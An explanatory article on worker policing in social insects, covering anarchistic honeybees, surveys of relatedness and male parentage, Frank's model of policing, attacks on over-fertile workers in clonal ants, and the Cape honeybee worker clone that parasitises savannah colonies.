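If policing relies on telling worker-laid eggs from queen-laid ones, a worker could escape it by laying eggs that resemble the queen's. In a few rare "anarchistic" honeybee lineages, workers reproduce even when a queen is present, and they appear to use this method. According to *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*, they make more of one of the queen's pheromones, and their eggs carry high levels of chemicals typical of queen-laid eggs, which presumably protect the eggs from removal.

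Anarchists also seem to contribute less work. In *Towards a molecular definition of worker sterility*, Thompson, Kucharski and colleagues (2006) compared gene activity in anarchistic and ordinary workers. They swapped young bees between colonies to control for environment. Three genes differed significantly in activity. Two encode proteins in royal jelly, the food workers make for larvae, and both were less active in the anarchists' heads. This fits the anarchists' known tendency to avoid caring for brood.

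Such cheating may be harder in the common wasp, where one hormone seems to control both a worker's fertility and the queen-like chemicals on her eggs. A worker whose eggs passed as the queen's would probably smell fertile herself, and her nestmates could attack her. Pleiotropy here again makes cheating harmful to the cheater herself, though mutation might break the link, as it can in *Pseudomonas*.

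Other workers avoid policing by laying eggs outside their own colony. Workers of two Asian honeybees, *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana*, lay in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Eggs laid by Cape honeybee workers can escape removal in colonies of another subspecies.

Policing can also defend a colony against outsiders. In *Policing is more effective against eggs of non-natal versus natal workers*, Holland, Zanette and colleagues placed eggs from outsiders and from workers born in the colony into bumblebee colonies. Before the colony's own workers had begun to lay, 15 per cent of the outsiders' eggs remained after 20 hours, compared with 24 per cent of eggs from workers born in the colony. After the colony's workers had begun to lay, the researchers found no such difference. The colonies removed most eggs of both kinds at either stage, so policing seems to work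 against cheaters from both inside and outside the group.

### Two surveys with opposite conclusions

The relatedness arithmetic makes a prediction about species as well as individuals. Workers should police each other where queens mate with more than two males, and tolerate each other's sons where queens mate once. (Several related queens in one colony can have the same effect as multiple mating.)

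Hammond and Keller (2004) tested this in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* with genetic data from 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps). They found no significant link between relatedness and the proportion of males that were workers' sons, and the slight trend was the opposite of the one predicted. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's. Yet in 30 of those 43, workers produced less than a tenth of the males.

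Two years later Wenseleers and Ratnieks published a survey of 109 species, which Ratnieks summarises in his lecture. Ninety of the species had data on who produced the males. Workers produced an average of 14 per cent of the males in the 75 species where relatedness favours workers' sons, and 0.14 per cent in the 15 where it favours the queen's sons. Worker policing occurred in all 7 of the studied species where relatedness favours it, but in only 7 of the 34 others. These differences remained significant when the researchers allowed for shared ancestry.

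The surveys most likely disagree because they had different numbers of informative species. Hammond and Keller's survey had only seven species in which relatedness favours the queen's sons, while the larger survey had 15. Some of the seven were close relatives that had probably inherited multiple mating from a common ancestor. After allowing for ancestry, Hammond and Keller had just three independent comparisons between these species and the rest.

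The pattern is also easy to miss. Workers produce almost no males in species where relatedness favours policing, but in species where it doesn't, their share ranges from none to most. Most of Hammond and Keller's sample already came from the second group, and adding more such species does little to reveal the difference.

In both surveys, however, workers mostly raise the queen's sons, even where they would gain by raising each other's. Relatedness can explain why worker reproduction is so rare under multiply mated queens, but not why it is also uncommon under so many singly mated ones.

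Comparisons within species give mixed results. In the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica*, colonies whose queen has mated several times raise relatively few workers' sons, as predicted. Hammond and Keller list four ant species in which male production contradicts the prediction. In three of these, workers adjust the colony's sex ratio according to relatedness, so they apparently can detect the relevant differences but don't use them to decide whose sons to raise.

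### Other reasons to eat an egg

In 2004, Pirk and colleagues suggested instead that honeybee workers remove other workers' eggs because many are dead or dying. Studies of hatching rates have given conflicting results, so worker-laid eggs may be somewhat less viable. But a modest difference couldn't produce the near-total removal seen in 1989. Queenless colonies also raise large batches of males from worker-laid eggs, so many of these eggs must be healthy. Ratnieks and Wenseleers consider the idea disproved, because later work found that honeybees do not remove dead queen-laid eggs.

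Workers might also eat eggs to change the colony's sex ratio. If the queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness is 0.75 to her sisters and only 0.25 to her brothers, so she gains when the colony raises more females. Worker-laid eggs are always male, and killing males as eggs wastes little food. *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris* (Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks, 2005) found that workers almost never ate queen-laid eggs, presumably because many of those would have become sisters. This fits the sex-ratio explanation but doesn't distinguish it from others, since policing for any reason should spare sisters. The incentive is much weaker in honeybees, because a worker's average relatedness to her sisters is only 0.30 when the queen has mated with ten males.

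A third possibility is that policing makes the colony more productive. Workers who lay spend time on fights and eggs instead of food and brood, and a colony can end up with more male eggs than it can raise. The gain need not be large. Imagine a colony with a singly mated queen that raises 100 new queens and 100 males, ten of which would be workers' sons if nobody intervened. To a worker who lays no eggs, that brood is worth

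100 × 0.75 + 90 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.375 = 101.25

Replacing the ten nephews with brothers reduces the total to 100. Policing is still worthwhile if it lets the colony raise just 1.25 per cent more young. If all 100 males would have been workers' sons, the colony would have to raise 12.5 per cent more.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from species that police without any benefit from relatedness. European hornet queens mate once, yet the workers destroy nearly all of each other's eggs. Tree wasp queens also mostly mate once. Wenseleers and colleagues filmed eight otherwise natural colonies of this wasp, in which workers laid about half of the male eggs. Within 16 hours, the queen and workers had removed 91 per cent of worker-laid eggs but only 4 per cent of the queen's. The queen and the workers each did about half of the killing. They also attacked workers trying to lay and stopped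 about a fifth of the attempts.

But eating an egg doesn't recover the work its mother failed to do. Productivity better explains attacks on laying workers, which can make them return to work, or egg removal so reliable that workers evolve not to lay. Some of the wasps may also have been competing rather than policing for the colony's benefit, since in five cases the attacker had just laid an egg herself. Productivity alone also doesn't explain why workers' sons are a hundred times rarer where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons.

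In honeybees both reasons favor policing, so observing honeybees can't show how much each one matters. Separating the two requires a colony in which relatedness gives workers no reason to prefer one mother's young to another's. *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant* reports that policing occurs even in such colonies.

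## Clonal ants: policing where there is almost no genetic conflict

Policing in a clonal colony is puzzling because the best-known model of how policing evolves, which the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank proposed in 1995, predicts that clones shouldn't do it. Frank's model builds on the one from the first section, in which the selfish share of each member's effort evolves to 1 minus the group's relatedness.

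### Why clones should not police

Suppose a member puts a fraction z_i of its effort into grabbing a larger share of the group's output, and the average in its group is z. Its fitness is

(z_i/z)(1 − z)

The first part is its share compared with the average member's. The second is the group's output, which falls as members become more selfish.

To see where the earlier result comes from, let a member raise its own z_i by a tiny amount d. If r is the average relatedness across the group, including the member itself, the group average rises by rd. The member gains d(1 − z)/z from its own grabbing. It loses r times that amount because its relatives grab more too, and another rd because output falls. Gains and losses balance when

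(1 − r)(1 − z)/z = r

which gives z = 1 − r. The group's output, and so the average member's fitness, is then r.

Frank's addition was to let members pay to suppress the grabbing. Let a_i be a member's investment in policing and a the group's average. Policing cancels a fraction a of the competition, and members share that part equally. Fitness becomes

(a − c·a_i + (1 − a)z_i/z)(1 − (1 − a)z)

where c is the cost of policing at full effort. With no policing this is the earlier formula. With full policing (a = 1) it is 1 − c for everyone, however hard a member tries to grab.

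Now let a member of an unpoliced group police by a tiny amount d. It gives up cd of its share of an output of r, a cost of crd. The group's average policing rises by rd, which recovers rd(1 − r) of the lost output. Policing spreads if the second amount is larger, so the condition is

r < 1 − c

Policing spreads when a fully policed group (fitness 1 − c) would do better than an unpoliced one (fitness r). At r = 0.5, selfishness wastes half the output, and policing with c = 0.1 would raise average fitness from 0.5 to 0.9. At r = 0.95, selfishness wastes only a twentieth, so the same policing would lower average fitness from 0.95 to 0.9. At r = 1, there is no selfishness to suppress, so policing would only lower fitness.

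Frank (1996) called it surprising that low relatedness should favour policing more than high relatedness does, since low relatedness usually works against cooperation. (Some relatedness is still necessary, because the policer alone pays for a benefit that the whole group shares.)

An experiment with *Temnothorax unifasciatus*, an ant with ordinary queens, supports the prediction. According to *Policing effectiveness depends on relatedness and group size*, policing among close relatives worked well in small groups but poorly in large ones. When the researchers lowered relatedness, policing worked equally well in both. Group size also seems to matter, because one selfish worker does proportionately more damage to a small colony.

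### Cooperation without relatedness

Policing is one way to repress competition within a group. In *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, Frank (2003) ranks such repression beside kin selection as a major force in the evolution of cooperation. If members can't gain at each other's expense, they can do better only by helping the group do better, whether or not they are related.

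The standard example, which Frank credits to the biologist Egbert Leigh, is fair meiosis. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each chromosome of a pair an equal chance of being passed on. A gene variant that got into 60 per cent of its bearer's offspring instead of 50 per cent, but reduced their number from ten to nine, would leave 5.4 copies instead of 5 and so spread at the body's expense. With fair meiosis, a variant that reduced the number of offspring in the same way would leave only 4.5 copies, and selection would remove it.

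Egg-eating in a honeybee colony similarly leaves a worker almost no way to reproduce except through the queen. Two clonal ant species also have an arrangement like this, even though clones shouldn't need one.

### Too many egg-layers in *Platythyrea*

The ant *Platythyrea punctata* lives in rotten wood in the American tropics, in colonies of a few to just over a hundred workers. Its workers can clone themselves by laying unfertilised eggs, a process called thelytoky. In Puerto Rico the colonies have no queen. One worker, or occasionally two, lays all the eggs, although every worker could.

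Hartmann, Wantia and colleagues (2003) reported in *Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant* that workers attack any other worker that starts to lay eggs, which keeps the number of egg-layers low. The researchers split a colony in two, so that the half without an egg-layer produced one of its own, and then reunited the halves.

*Regulation of worker reproduction in ants* (Brunner 2010) describes a later experiment with the same design, on six colonies of 45 to 59 ants that tests had shown to be genetically uniform. A new layer appeared in the second half within 5 to 15 days. Before the split, the ants had done little more than box each other with their antennae, but after the reunion they bit, stung and dragged nestmates. In four of the six colonies, layers received significantly more attacks than other workers.

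| Colony | Non-layers that attacked a layer | Attacks on the old layer | Attacks on new layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 7 of 40 | 0 | 15 |
| K2 | 4 of 33 | 4 | 2 |
| K3 | 15 of 29 | 21 | 0 |
| K6 (two new layers) | 20 of 38 | 51 | 49 |
| K7 | 1 of 20 | 0 | 2 |
| K8 | 2 of 12 | 3 | 2 |

Of the 149 attacks in the table, 84 were by layers on each other, mostly in colony K6. The ants did not consistently side with the old layer or the new one. That makes sense if the aim is only to have fewer layers, since in a clone it makes no genetic difference which worker lays. A change of smell during the separation probably didn't cause the attacks, because in three colonies the attackers included young ants that had emerged after the reunion.

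A clone may benefit from having only one layer if its colony cannot rear more young. Hartmann and colleagues also changed the number of eggs and young in their colonies. As Brunner summarises the result, colonies given extra brood did not raise more offspring, so they may be unable to rear the young of a second layer. The colony would then lose a worker without gaining offspring. Ratnieks and Wenseleers note that in some ants of the same group, the ponerines, attacks make a layer's ovaries shrink, which could put her back to work.

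This is direct evidence that extra eggs are wasted, but the attacks also closely resemble a struggle for the right to lay. When Brunner and her colleagues removed all the egg-layers from the reunited colonies, the workers that had attacked most were the ones that later had active ovaries. New eggs appeared within two or three days, which suggests that these workers had begun preparing to lay while still attacking others.

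In a clone, such a struggle would bring the winner no genetic gain. Brunner suggests that fighting might instead ensure that the most fertile worker takes over, which would benefit the whole colony. Frank's 1996 work offers a related explanation. If members differ in strength, the strongest should do most of the policing, and they may also be the most fertile. Both explanations work without a conflict of interest, but neither has been tested directly in this ant.

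Splitting and reuniting colonies may also exaggerate the violence. In *Temnothorax unifasciatus*, Brunner split and reunited eight colonies, and in eight others removed only the queen and later put her back. Workers began to lay in both sets, but the attacks on them were much worse in the split colonies. Splitting a colony separates workers from their former superiors and subordinates, so some of the fighting after a reunion may be about rank. The same could be true of *Platythyrea*.

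### Laying out of step in the raider ant

The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi* (formerly *Cerapachys biroi*), provides a cleaner case because its workers attack each other without any splitting of colonies. It has no queens and no ranks, and all workers lay at some time in their lives. They do so in step, on a cycle of about 34 days:

- In the reproductive phase, which lasts 18 days, the ants stay in the nest and lay a batch of eggs. The phase ends when the eggs hatch and the previous batch of young emerges as adults.
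- In the foraging phase, which lasts 16 days, nobody normally lays. The ants raid the nests of other species and feed the stolen brood to their larvae, until the larvae turn into pupae.

In *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant*, Serafino Teseo and colleagues watched 11 colonies of roughly 500 to 5,000 ants for 13 months. Workers occasionally dragged a nestmate out of the nest, pinned her by her legs, and bit and stung her for hours or even days. These attacks often killed the victim.

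The researchers dissected 201 victims and 198 attackers and counted their ovarioles, the tubes in which eggs develop. They found four to six ovarioles in 92.5 per cent of the victims and two in 93.4 per cent of the attackers. Ants with four or more make up about 5 per cent of a normal colony, so on these figures they were more than 200 times as likely to be attacked as the rest.

Whether a very fertile worker was attacked also depended on the phase of the cycle. Of 167 attacks for which the researchers noted the date in the cycle, 85 per cent fell in the foraging phase, 5 per cent in the reproductive phase and the rest at the transition. The victims' ovaries were still as developed as those of normal layers in the reproductive phase, while other fertile workers' ovaries had shrunk. Judging by the darkness of their bodies, the victims were about a month old, so they had just been through their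 first laying period and had failed to stop.

The presence of larvae should have kept the victims' ovaries inactive. To show this, the team set up 16 small colonies and dissected 1,335 ants over about a week. The ants' ovaries became active only in colonies without larvae. The researchers confirmed the effect by moving larvae from one set of colonies to another on the third day. Yet the victims in the main study had active ovaries even though they were surrounded by larvae.

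Even a few such ants could disrupt the colony. Eggs laid during the foraging phase would hatch when the other ants should be laying, and the new larvae would suppress their ovaries. Teseo and colleagues expect that without policing, colonies would stop alternating between phases.

They did not measure how much that would harm a colony, and their argument that it would is indirect. Without larvae, a raider ant can develop and lay eggs in five to nine days, so a colony of workers that ignored the cycle could lay several times as often. If that produced more surviving ants, such colonies should have replaced the others, and they haven't. The cycle therefore presumably has some large benefit, but the experiment doesn't show what it is.

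### Correcting errors

In both species, the proposed explanation is that policing keeps the colony working efficiently. Hammond and Keller call this the efficiency hypothesis, as opposed to the relatedness hypothesis, which explains much about policing in honeybees. In *Social Evolution*, a commentary on the raider ants, Oldroyd (2013) also thought they highlighted the role of colony economics.

This doesn't contradict the logic of Frank's model, in which selfishness is the only thing that can go wrong. Suppose that members also make mistakes, which would cost the group a small share e of its output even if nobody were selfish, and that policing stops these too. A little algebra changes the condition for policing to spread from c < 1 − r to approximately

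c < (1 − r) + e

The first term is the loss from conflict and the second is the loss from error. At r = 0.99, conflict alone would justify policing only if the loss from policing itself were less than 1 per cent. If errors would make the colony lose another 5 per cent, policing is worthwhile up to a loss of about 6 per cent, and most of its benefit comes from correcting errors.

The same reasoning explains why clones may be quick to kill. In a colony of 500 identical ants, killing one removes about a five-hundredth of the workforce and takes up the attackers' time. The colony benefits if she would otherwise have reduced its output by more than that. Losing her offspring is no additional loss, because her nestmates' offspring are genetically identical to hers.

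Teseo and colleagues estimate that between 0.09 and 0.9 per cent of all workers are attacked, which they think is too often for new mutations to explain why clonal ants make such mistakes. More likely, they suggest, workers vary in how strongly they respond to larvae, as they vary in the number of ovarioles, because of epigenetic differences (lasting differences in how genes are used, without a change in the DNA itself). A few very fertile workers would then respond so weakly that their ovaries stay active even when larvae are present.

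### Could there be real conflict after all?

Alternatively, these colonies may be less uniform than they look, which is a serious possibility for *Platythyrea*. Kellner, Barth and Heinze (2010), in *Colony fusion causes within-colony variation in a parthenogenetic ant*, found that most colonies are single clones but that fusion between colonies is fairly common. *Adaptive phenotypic variation among clonal ant workers* adds that researchers checked the species' clonality with only five genetic markers, which could miss some differences.

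Even infrequent fusion can matter. If one colony in ten contained two unrelated clones in equal numbers, relatedness would be 0.5 in that colony and 1 in the others, so the average would be 0.95. Workers that couldn't tell which kind of colony they were in would gain from policing if the losses from it were below 5 per cent, even if extra egg-layers did no accidental harm.

There is also some evidence that mixing clones makes a difference. In *Absence of Nepotism in Genetically Heterogeneous Colonies of a Clonal Ant*, Kellner and Heinze (2011) found more aggression in colonies of two clones than in colonies of one. But the single-clone colonies also showed some aggression, and Brunner's six uniform colonies policed too, so mixing can't be the trigger for policing every time. It could still help explain why policing evolved or why it persists.

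In the raider ant, mixed colonies are a much less likely explanation. *Non–nest mate discrimination and clonal colony structure in the parthenogenetic ant* (Kronauer, Tsuji and colleagues, 2013) reports genotypes for 225 workers from 22 colonies on Okinawa. The island has two asexual lineages, and no colony contained both. The samples would have missed a second lineage that made up a quarter of a colony only about 6 per cent of the time. Average similarity within colonies was 0.99.

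Colonies also seem able to keep strangers out. In staged encounters, ants reacted significantly more to outsiders than to nestmates in eight of nine pairings between the two lineages, but in only two of ten pairings within a lineage.

In eight colonies, Teseo and colleagues found that victims, attackers and bystanders were identical at six to eight genetic markers. Two more colonies contained two types that differed by a single marker variant, and neither type was over-represented among the victims. The timing of the attacks also suggests that the victims were not a foreign lineage exploiting the colony. Such a lineage would do best to lay extra eggs in the reproductive phase, when all the ants are laying and its own eggs would not stand out.

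Mutants are harder to exclude, because six or eight markers would almost certainly miss a single new mutation. The attack rate doesn't exclude them either, because although new mutations may be too rare to explain it, an old one could persist in a colony and produce some victims in every generation. Raider ants probably start new colonies in groups, so no single-founder bottleneck separates a mutant line from the rest. Researchers have since found an inherited parasitic form in this species.

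Teseo and colleagues accept that some victims may be mutants, but expect mutant lines to be rare because they would be unstable in clonal groups. Researchers could estimate how many victims are mutants by rescuing some and raising their daughters among normal workers. A mutant's daughters should mostly ignore larvae, as their mother did, whereas the daughters of an ant with a developmental fault should mostly behave normally, unless she passes the fault on to them.

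Teseo and colleagues can't rule out that policing first evolved in a sexual ancestor, where workers had different genetic interests. Okinawa's raider ants descend from ants that people probably carried there from mainland Asia, and the evidence for almost complete asexuality comes from such introduced populations. If policing did evolve in a sexual ancestor, conflict would explain its origin, and the need to keep the colony synchronised would explain why clones still have it.

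## Cape honeybees: a worker clone that takes over other colonies

The Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, of southern South Africa reproduces partly like an ordinary honeybee and partly like a clonal ant. Its queens mate and lay fertilised eggs, as other honeybee queens do. Its workers can't mate, but they lay eggs that grow into daughters almost genetically identical to themselves. Since 1990, one lineage of these workers has spread through the colonies of a neighbouring subspecies and destroyed many thousands of them.

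### A daughter without a father

To make an egg, a cell with two sets of chromosomes copies them and then divides twice, which produces four nuclei with one set each. In most honeybees, one of these becomes the nucleus of the egg, and an unfertilised egg keeps its single set and grows into a male. In a Cape worker's egg, the two central nuclei fuse, which restores the second set and makes the egg female. Cape workers can thus produce daughters from unfertilised eggs, which is called thelytoky, as the workers of the clonal ants do.

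*Anniversary of a beekeeper's discovery of thelytoky in Cape honey bees* (Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues, 2022) recounts how George Onions, an electrician who kept bees as a hobby, discovered that unmated Cape workers had daughters. He reported this in 1912, and a critic insisted that the workers must have mated. Savitri Verma and Friedrich Ruttner did not show that the nuclei fuse until 1983.

The two nuclei that fuse come from opposite sides of the first division, so together they usually carry both of the mother's versions of each gene. They can carry two copies of the same version if paired chromosomes swap segments before they separate. Suppose swapping has fully shuffled a gene's two versions, A and B, among the four nuclei, so that two carry A and two carry B. If one of the fusing nuclei carries A, only one of the other three does too. The daughter therefore has a one-in-three chance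 of losing one of the versions. Holmes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2010) also use this figure in *Maternity of emergency queens in the Cape honey bee, Apis mellifera capensis*.

At that rate, a lineage would keep both versions of fewer than 2 per cent of such genes after ten generations. But *Reproductive conflicts in honeybee colonies* (Pirk, 2001) reports that swapping is rare in Cape workers. Mother and daughter are therefore nearly identical, and biologists treat their relatedness as 1.

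### What a worker gains by laying

Thelytoky greatly increases what a worker gains by laying eggs and removes her genetic reason to stop other workers from laying. The table is for a colony whose queen has mated with ten males. It shows how many more copies of a worker's rare gene variant the colony raises, on average, when it replaces 100 offspring of one kind with 100 of another.

| Replacement | Other honeybees (sons) | Cape honeybee (daughters) |
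|---|---|---|
| The queen's offspring with the worker's own | +25 (0.25 to 0.5) | +70 (0.3 to 1) |
| Other workers' offspring with the queen's | +10 (0.15 to 0.25) | 0 (0.3 to 0.3) |

A sister's clone is genetically the same as the sister, so a worker is equally related, by 0.3 on average, to the queen's daughters and to other workers' daughters. She therefore gains nothing by eating the other workers' eggs.

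Jordan, Allsopp and colleagues (2008) point out in *Cheating honeybee workers produce royal offspring* that a worker gains most from a cloned daughter if that daughter becomes a queen. Any female larva can become a queen if the workers feed her enough, and a worker whose clone heads the next colony has in effect become its queen. The old queen has little reason to resist, because she is equally related (0.5) to her own daughters and to her workers' clones.

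### Do Cape workers still police?

J. M. Greeff predicted from this arithmetic in 1996 that policing should be weak or absent in Cape colonies. According to Pirk, Greeff added that if extra eggs make the colony less efficient, removing them could still be worthwhile, as it seems to be in clonal ants.

Evidence is mixed on how strongly Cape colonies police worker-laid eggs. Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks compared how quickly Cape colonies and colonies of the neighbouring savannah honeybee, *A. m. scutellata*, removed queen-laid and worker-laid eggs. Both subspecies policed worker-laid eggs, whichever subspecies had laid them. But *Social parasitism of queens and workers in the Cape honeybee* (Moritz, Lattorff and colleagues, 2010) describes policing as weaker in Cape colonies, citing a 1999 study. Beekeepers also often find workers' brood in the upper boxes of Cape hives, where a grid keeps the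 queen out.

Jordan and colleagues tested young workers just before they emerged and found that 0.8 per cent were not the resident queen's daughters. In ordinary honeybee colonies, only about 0.1 per cent of males are workers' sons. The researchers concluded that Cape workers police little or not at all. However, the number of workers' offspring that survive also depends on how many eggs workers lay, which the researchers did not count.

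Some of the disagreement may reflect real variation between colonies. Pirk found that egg removal changed with environmental conditions and weakened with distance from the queen. He also found that workers recognise eggs from other colonies, so experiments with transplanted eggs probably overstate how much policing occurs. These experiments can still show whether workers treat queen-laid and worker-laid eggs differently.

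Cape workers thus seem to police at least sometimes, although relatedness gives them no reason to. They may do so because policing makes the colony more efficient, or because they inherited the habit from ancestors whose workers laid male eggs. Wallberg, Pirk and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*, found very little overall genetic difference between Cape bees and other African honeybees. The populations therefore either separated recently or still interbreed, so policing may not have had time to disappear.

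### Who lays the next queen?

Jordan and colleagues investigated how often workers produce queens. They moved eight Cape colonies to flowering canola and kept them in small hives, which encouraged them to raise new queens and swarm. A queen's daughter and a worker's clone can have the same genotype, so the researchers first swapped queens or brood between colonies until no queen was related to the workers in her colony. They then genotyped the larvae and pupae in the queen cells.

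Seven colonies produced 39 young queens. Sixteen were daughters of the resident queen and 23 (59 per cent) were daughters of workers. Of those 23, eight were daughters of resident workers and 15 were daughters of parasitic workers from other colonies.

The percentages are rough, because one colony supplied ten of the 15 foreign-laid queens and another supplied seven of the eight laid by resident workers. The swaps could also have affected the result, because workers normally have a genetic reason to prefer their own queen's daughters to a stranger's, but here they were unrelated to both.

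Holmes and colleagues avoided the second problem. They removed the queens from 16 colonies without swapping any brood, and used the occasional loss of gene versions in clones to identify workers' daughters. Among the young queens collected five days later, at least two thirds were daughters of the colony's own workers and about a seventh were daughters of foreign workers. But in four of the six colonies that went on to raise a laying queen, that queen was a foreign worker's daughter.

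These foreign mothers may have come from Cape lineages that specialise in laying in other colonies' queen cells. They were probably not foragers that had returned to the wrong hive. About 7 per cent of the adult workers in Jordan's colonies came from other colonies, but none of those sampled could have been the mother of a young queen. In Holmes's experiment, parasites were about as common in colonies 100 metres apart as in colonies on the same pallet, and most came from outside the experiment. Jordan's foreign-laid queens also belonged to only a few lineages, and seven of the 15 queens had two identical versions of every marker tested, a sign of repeated cloning.

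Within the Cape honeybee's native range, such a takeover does not have to destroy the colony. Moritz and colleagues explain that a parasite's daughter that grows up as a queen can mate and produce ordinary workers, which work normally while she is present. The parasite's genes then depend on the colony's success.

### The spread from Pretoria

Allsopp (2020) reports in *Cape Honey Bee* that beekeepers moved about 400 Cape colonies in 1990 to the area around Pretoria, where savannah honeybees live. Dark workers soon appeared in the local bees' hives and laid eggs that produced more dark workers, and the local colonies dwindled and died. Mumoki and colleagues report that South African beekeepers lost an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 colonies in 1993.

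The parasites all descend from one worker. Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002), in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, attribute the small genetic differences among them to chromosomes swapping segments. According to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, the clone now covers about 275,000 square kilometres, somewhat more than the United Kingdom.

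Estimates of the continuing damage differ widely. That study refers to thousands of colonies lost each year, while Allsopp estimates 50,000. Mumoki and colleagues cite a survey from 2009 to 2011 in which beekeepers lost about 41 per cent of their colonies annually from all causes, of which the parasites were a significant one. In 2022 they wrote that the losses were continuing, mainly in the north.

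### How the parasites take over a colony

Parasites can enter a host colony by themselves or with a swarm that merges with it. Martin and colleagues identify two abilities that let them take over. The parasites can develop active ovaries while the host queen is still present, and their eggs escape the removal that worker-laid eggs normally face.

Parasites resemble queens in other ways. Wallberg and colleagues report that Cape workers have 10 to 20 ovarioles, compared with 1 to 5 in workers of other subspecies. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* describes how egg-laying parasites produce queen-like secretions from several glands and how hosts treat them as "false queens". Allsopp adds that host workers feed the parasites' larvae more than usual, which makes the adults more like queens.

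It is less clear how the eggs survive, because Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks found that savannah colonies remove eggs laid by Cape workers. The parasitic lineage may lay eggs that are unusually hard to detect, and where it lays them may also matter. Pirk found that savannah colonies removed no eggs far from the queen, whereas Cape colonies still removed some there.

The parasites don't forage or care for brood, and the host queen eventually dies. Her last eggs take about three weeks to become adults, and an ordinary worker lives for about six weeks, so almost all the host workers are dead about nine weeks after she stops laying. Parasitic workers live for three to five months, so many of them outlive the host workers and are left in a hive with no foragers to bring in food.

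The clone behaves like an obligate cheater, since a colony of only parasites can't support itself. But cloning doesn't by itself prevent workers from cooperating. Allsopp notes that queenless Cape colonies can persist for many months before replacing their queen.

### Identical to each other, unrelated to the host

The parasites in a host colony are related to each other by almost 1 and to their hosts by about 0. If a parasite gives up offspring to help a host worker, r is 0, so rb is 0 however large the benefit. Restraint could help her clonemates by keeping the host colony alive, and that benefit would count in full, but selection would favour restraint only if a longer-lived host colony produced more parasites.

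Even parasites with identical interests can do better by using up each host quickly while new hosts are plentiful. Suppose one type destroys its host colony in three months and takes over two new colonies in that time. A restrained type keeps its host alive for a year and takes over one new colony every four months. The restrained type gains three colonies from each host and the destructive type gains only two, but after a year, one infested colony has become 16 for the destructive type and only 7 for the restrained type.

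If hosts became scarce, the larger number of takeovers per host would matter more. But selection for restraint also needs genetic variation, and parasites that are all copies of one worker have almost none. If a mutation made one parasite more restrained, she would probably share her host with clonemates that lacked the mutation, and they would use up whatever she spared. Their similarity across the rest of the genome would make no difference, as with a new cheater among clonal cells. Restraint could spread more easily if a single parasite founded each infestation, because only her descendants would then use the host.

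The destructive behaviour may also date from a time when the parasites were not genetically identical. The 400 colonies probably brought many worker lineages north, and some would have competed inside the same hosts. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* notes that Cape workers vary genetically in reproductive dominance, so this competition favours the most dominant lineage. A lineage that exploited the host less would have left more of it to its rivals. Pirk interprets the clone as an example of short-sighted selection, which favours success inside a host even though it reduces longer-term spread.

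### How the clone outlasts its hosts

Like cheating bacteria that spread between patches, the clone persists if it reaches new colonies as fast as it destroys old ones. Newly emerged parasites seek out other colonies, and they live long enough to do so after the host workforce has begun to fail.

Beekeepers have made it much easier for the clone to reach new hosts. Mumoki and colleagues explain that after 1970 many beekeepers began moving hives from farm to farm to pollinate crops, which carried parasites to new hosts. Those who move their hives lose more colonies to the parasites. Most South African honeybees are wild, so beekeepers who replace dead colonies with wild swarms probably also give the clone a steady supply of hosts. Regulations have prohibited moving colonies between the Cape and savannah regions since 1993, but they can't stop a clone that is already established in the north.

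*Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* reports some resistance among savannah colonies. Queens may also help colonies resist, since *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* attributes their effect on parasitic workers to control of the workers' glandular secretions. Incomplete resistance could help the clone persist if it slows the parasites enough to leave some colonies uninfested for the clone to take over later.

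The clone also has to avoid genetic decay. If it kept losing one version of its genes, harmful variants that a healthy version had masked would take effect. Yet Allsopp cites a 2011 study that found the lineage had kept its variation despite at least ten years of inbreeding. This is probably partly because its chromosomes rarely swap segments. Selection may explain the rest, because daughters that lose an important version are less likely to survive or reproduce. At the gene that determines sex, for example, a bee with two identical versions develops as a male, so it can't continue the worker lineage.

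### One gene or many?

Biologists disagree about which genetic change causes thelytoky. Early breeding experiments pointed to a single gene on chromosome 13, and one group proposed that losing nine DNA letters from a gene called *gemini* causes it. Wallberg and colleagues found the same deletion at similar frequencies, about 30 to 40 per cent, in Cape bees and in two African subspecies that don't normally reproduce by thelytoky. They concluded that the deletion was unlikely to be the main cause.

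They also compared the genomes of ten Cape bees with those of 20 bees from the two other subspecies. Twelve regions showed strong signs of recent selection in the Cape bees. All the sampled Cape bees differed from all the others at 45 single-letter positions, 36 of them around the gene *GB45239* on chromosome 11 and nine around *Ethr*, a hormone-receptor gene on chromosome 1. Part of the protein that *GB45239* encodes resembles proteins that help organise chromosomes, so it could plausibly affect how nuclei divide or fuse. But a comparison between populations can't show which trait each region affects, and some may influence ovary size, colour or adaptation to the Cape environment instead.

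Two later studies each singled out one of these regions. In *A single SNP turns a social honey bee (Apis mellifera) worker into a selfish parasite* (2019), Aumer, Stolle and colleagues used genetic mapping, population data and measurements of gene activity over time to link thelytoky to a change in one DNA letter. The change lies in a stretch of chromosome that includes *Ethr* and does not swap segments with its partner chromosome. They suggest that harmful variants, kept in balance by selection, explain why the trait doesn't easily spread to other subspecies. In 2020 Yagound and colleagues instead identified *GB45239* as the gene responsible.

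Both candidates fit the 2016 evidence of selection, so that evidence can't settle the dispute. Mumoki and colleagues call for experiments that switch off or edit the candidate genes. If changing one of them made Cape workers lay male eggs, or made non-Cape workers lay female ones, the case for that gene would be much stronger.

Even then, a gene for thelytoky would not necessarily explain parasitism. Wallberg and colleagues note that workers of other subspecies also produce daughters this way, from fewer than 1 per cent of their eggs. A successful parasite must also activate her ovaries while a queen is present, smell like a queen and lay eggs that the host's workers don't remove. One gene could influence several of these traits, or they could have evolved through selection on many genes.

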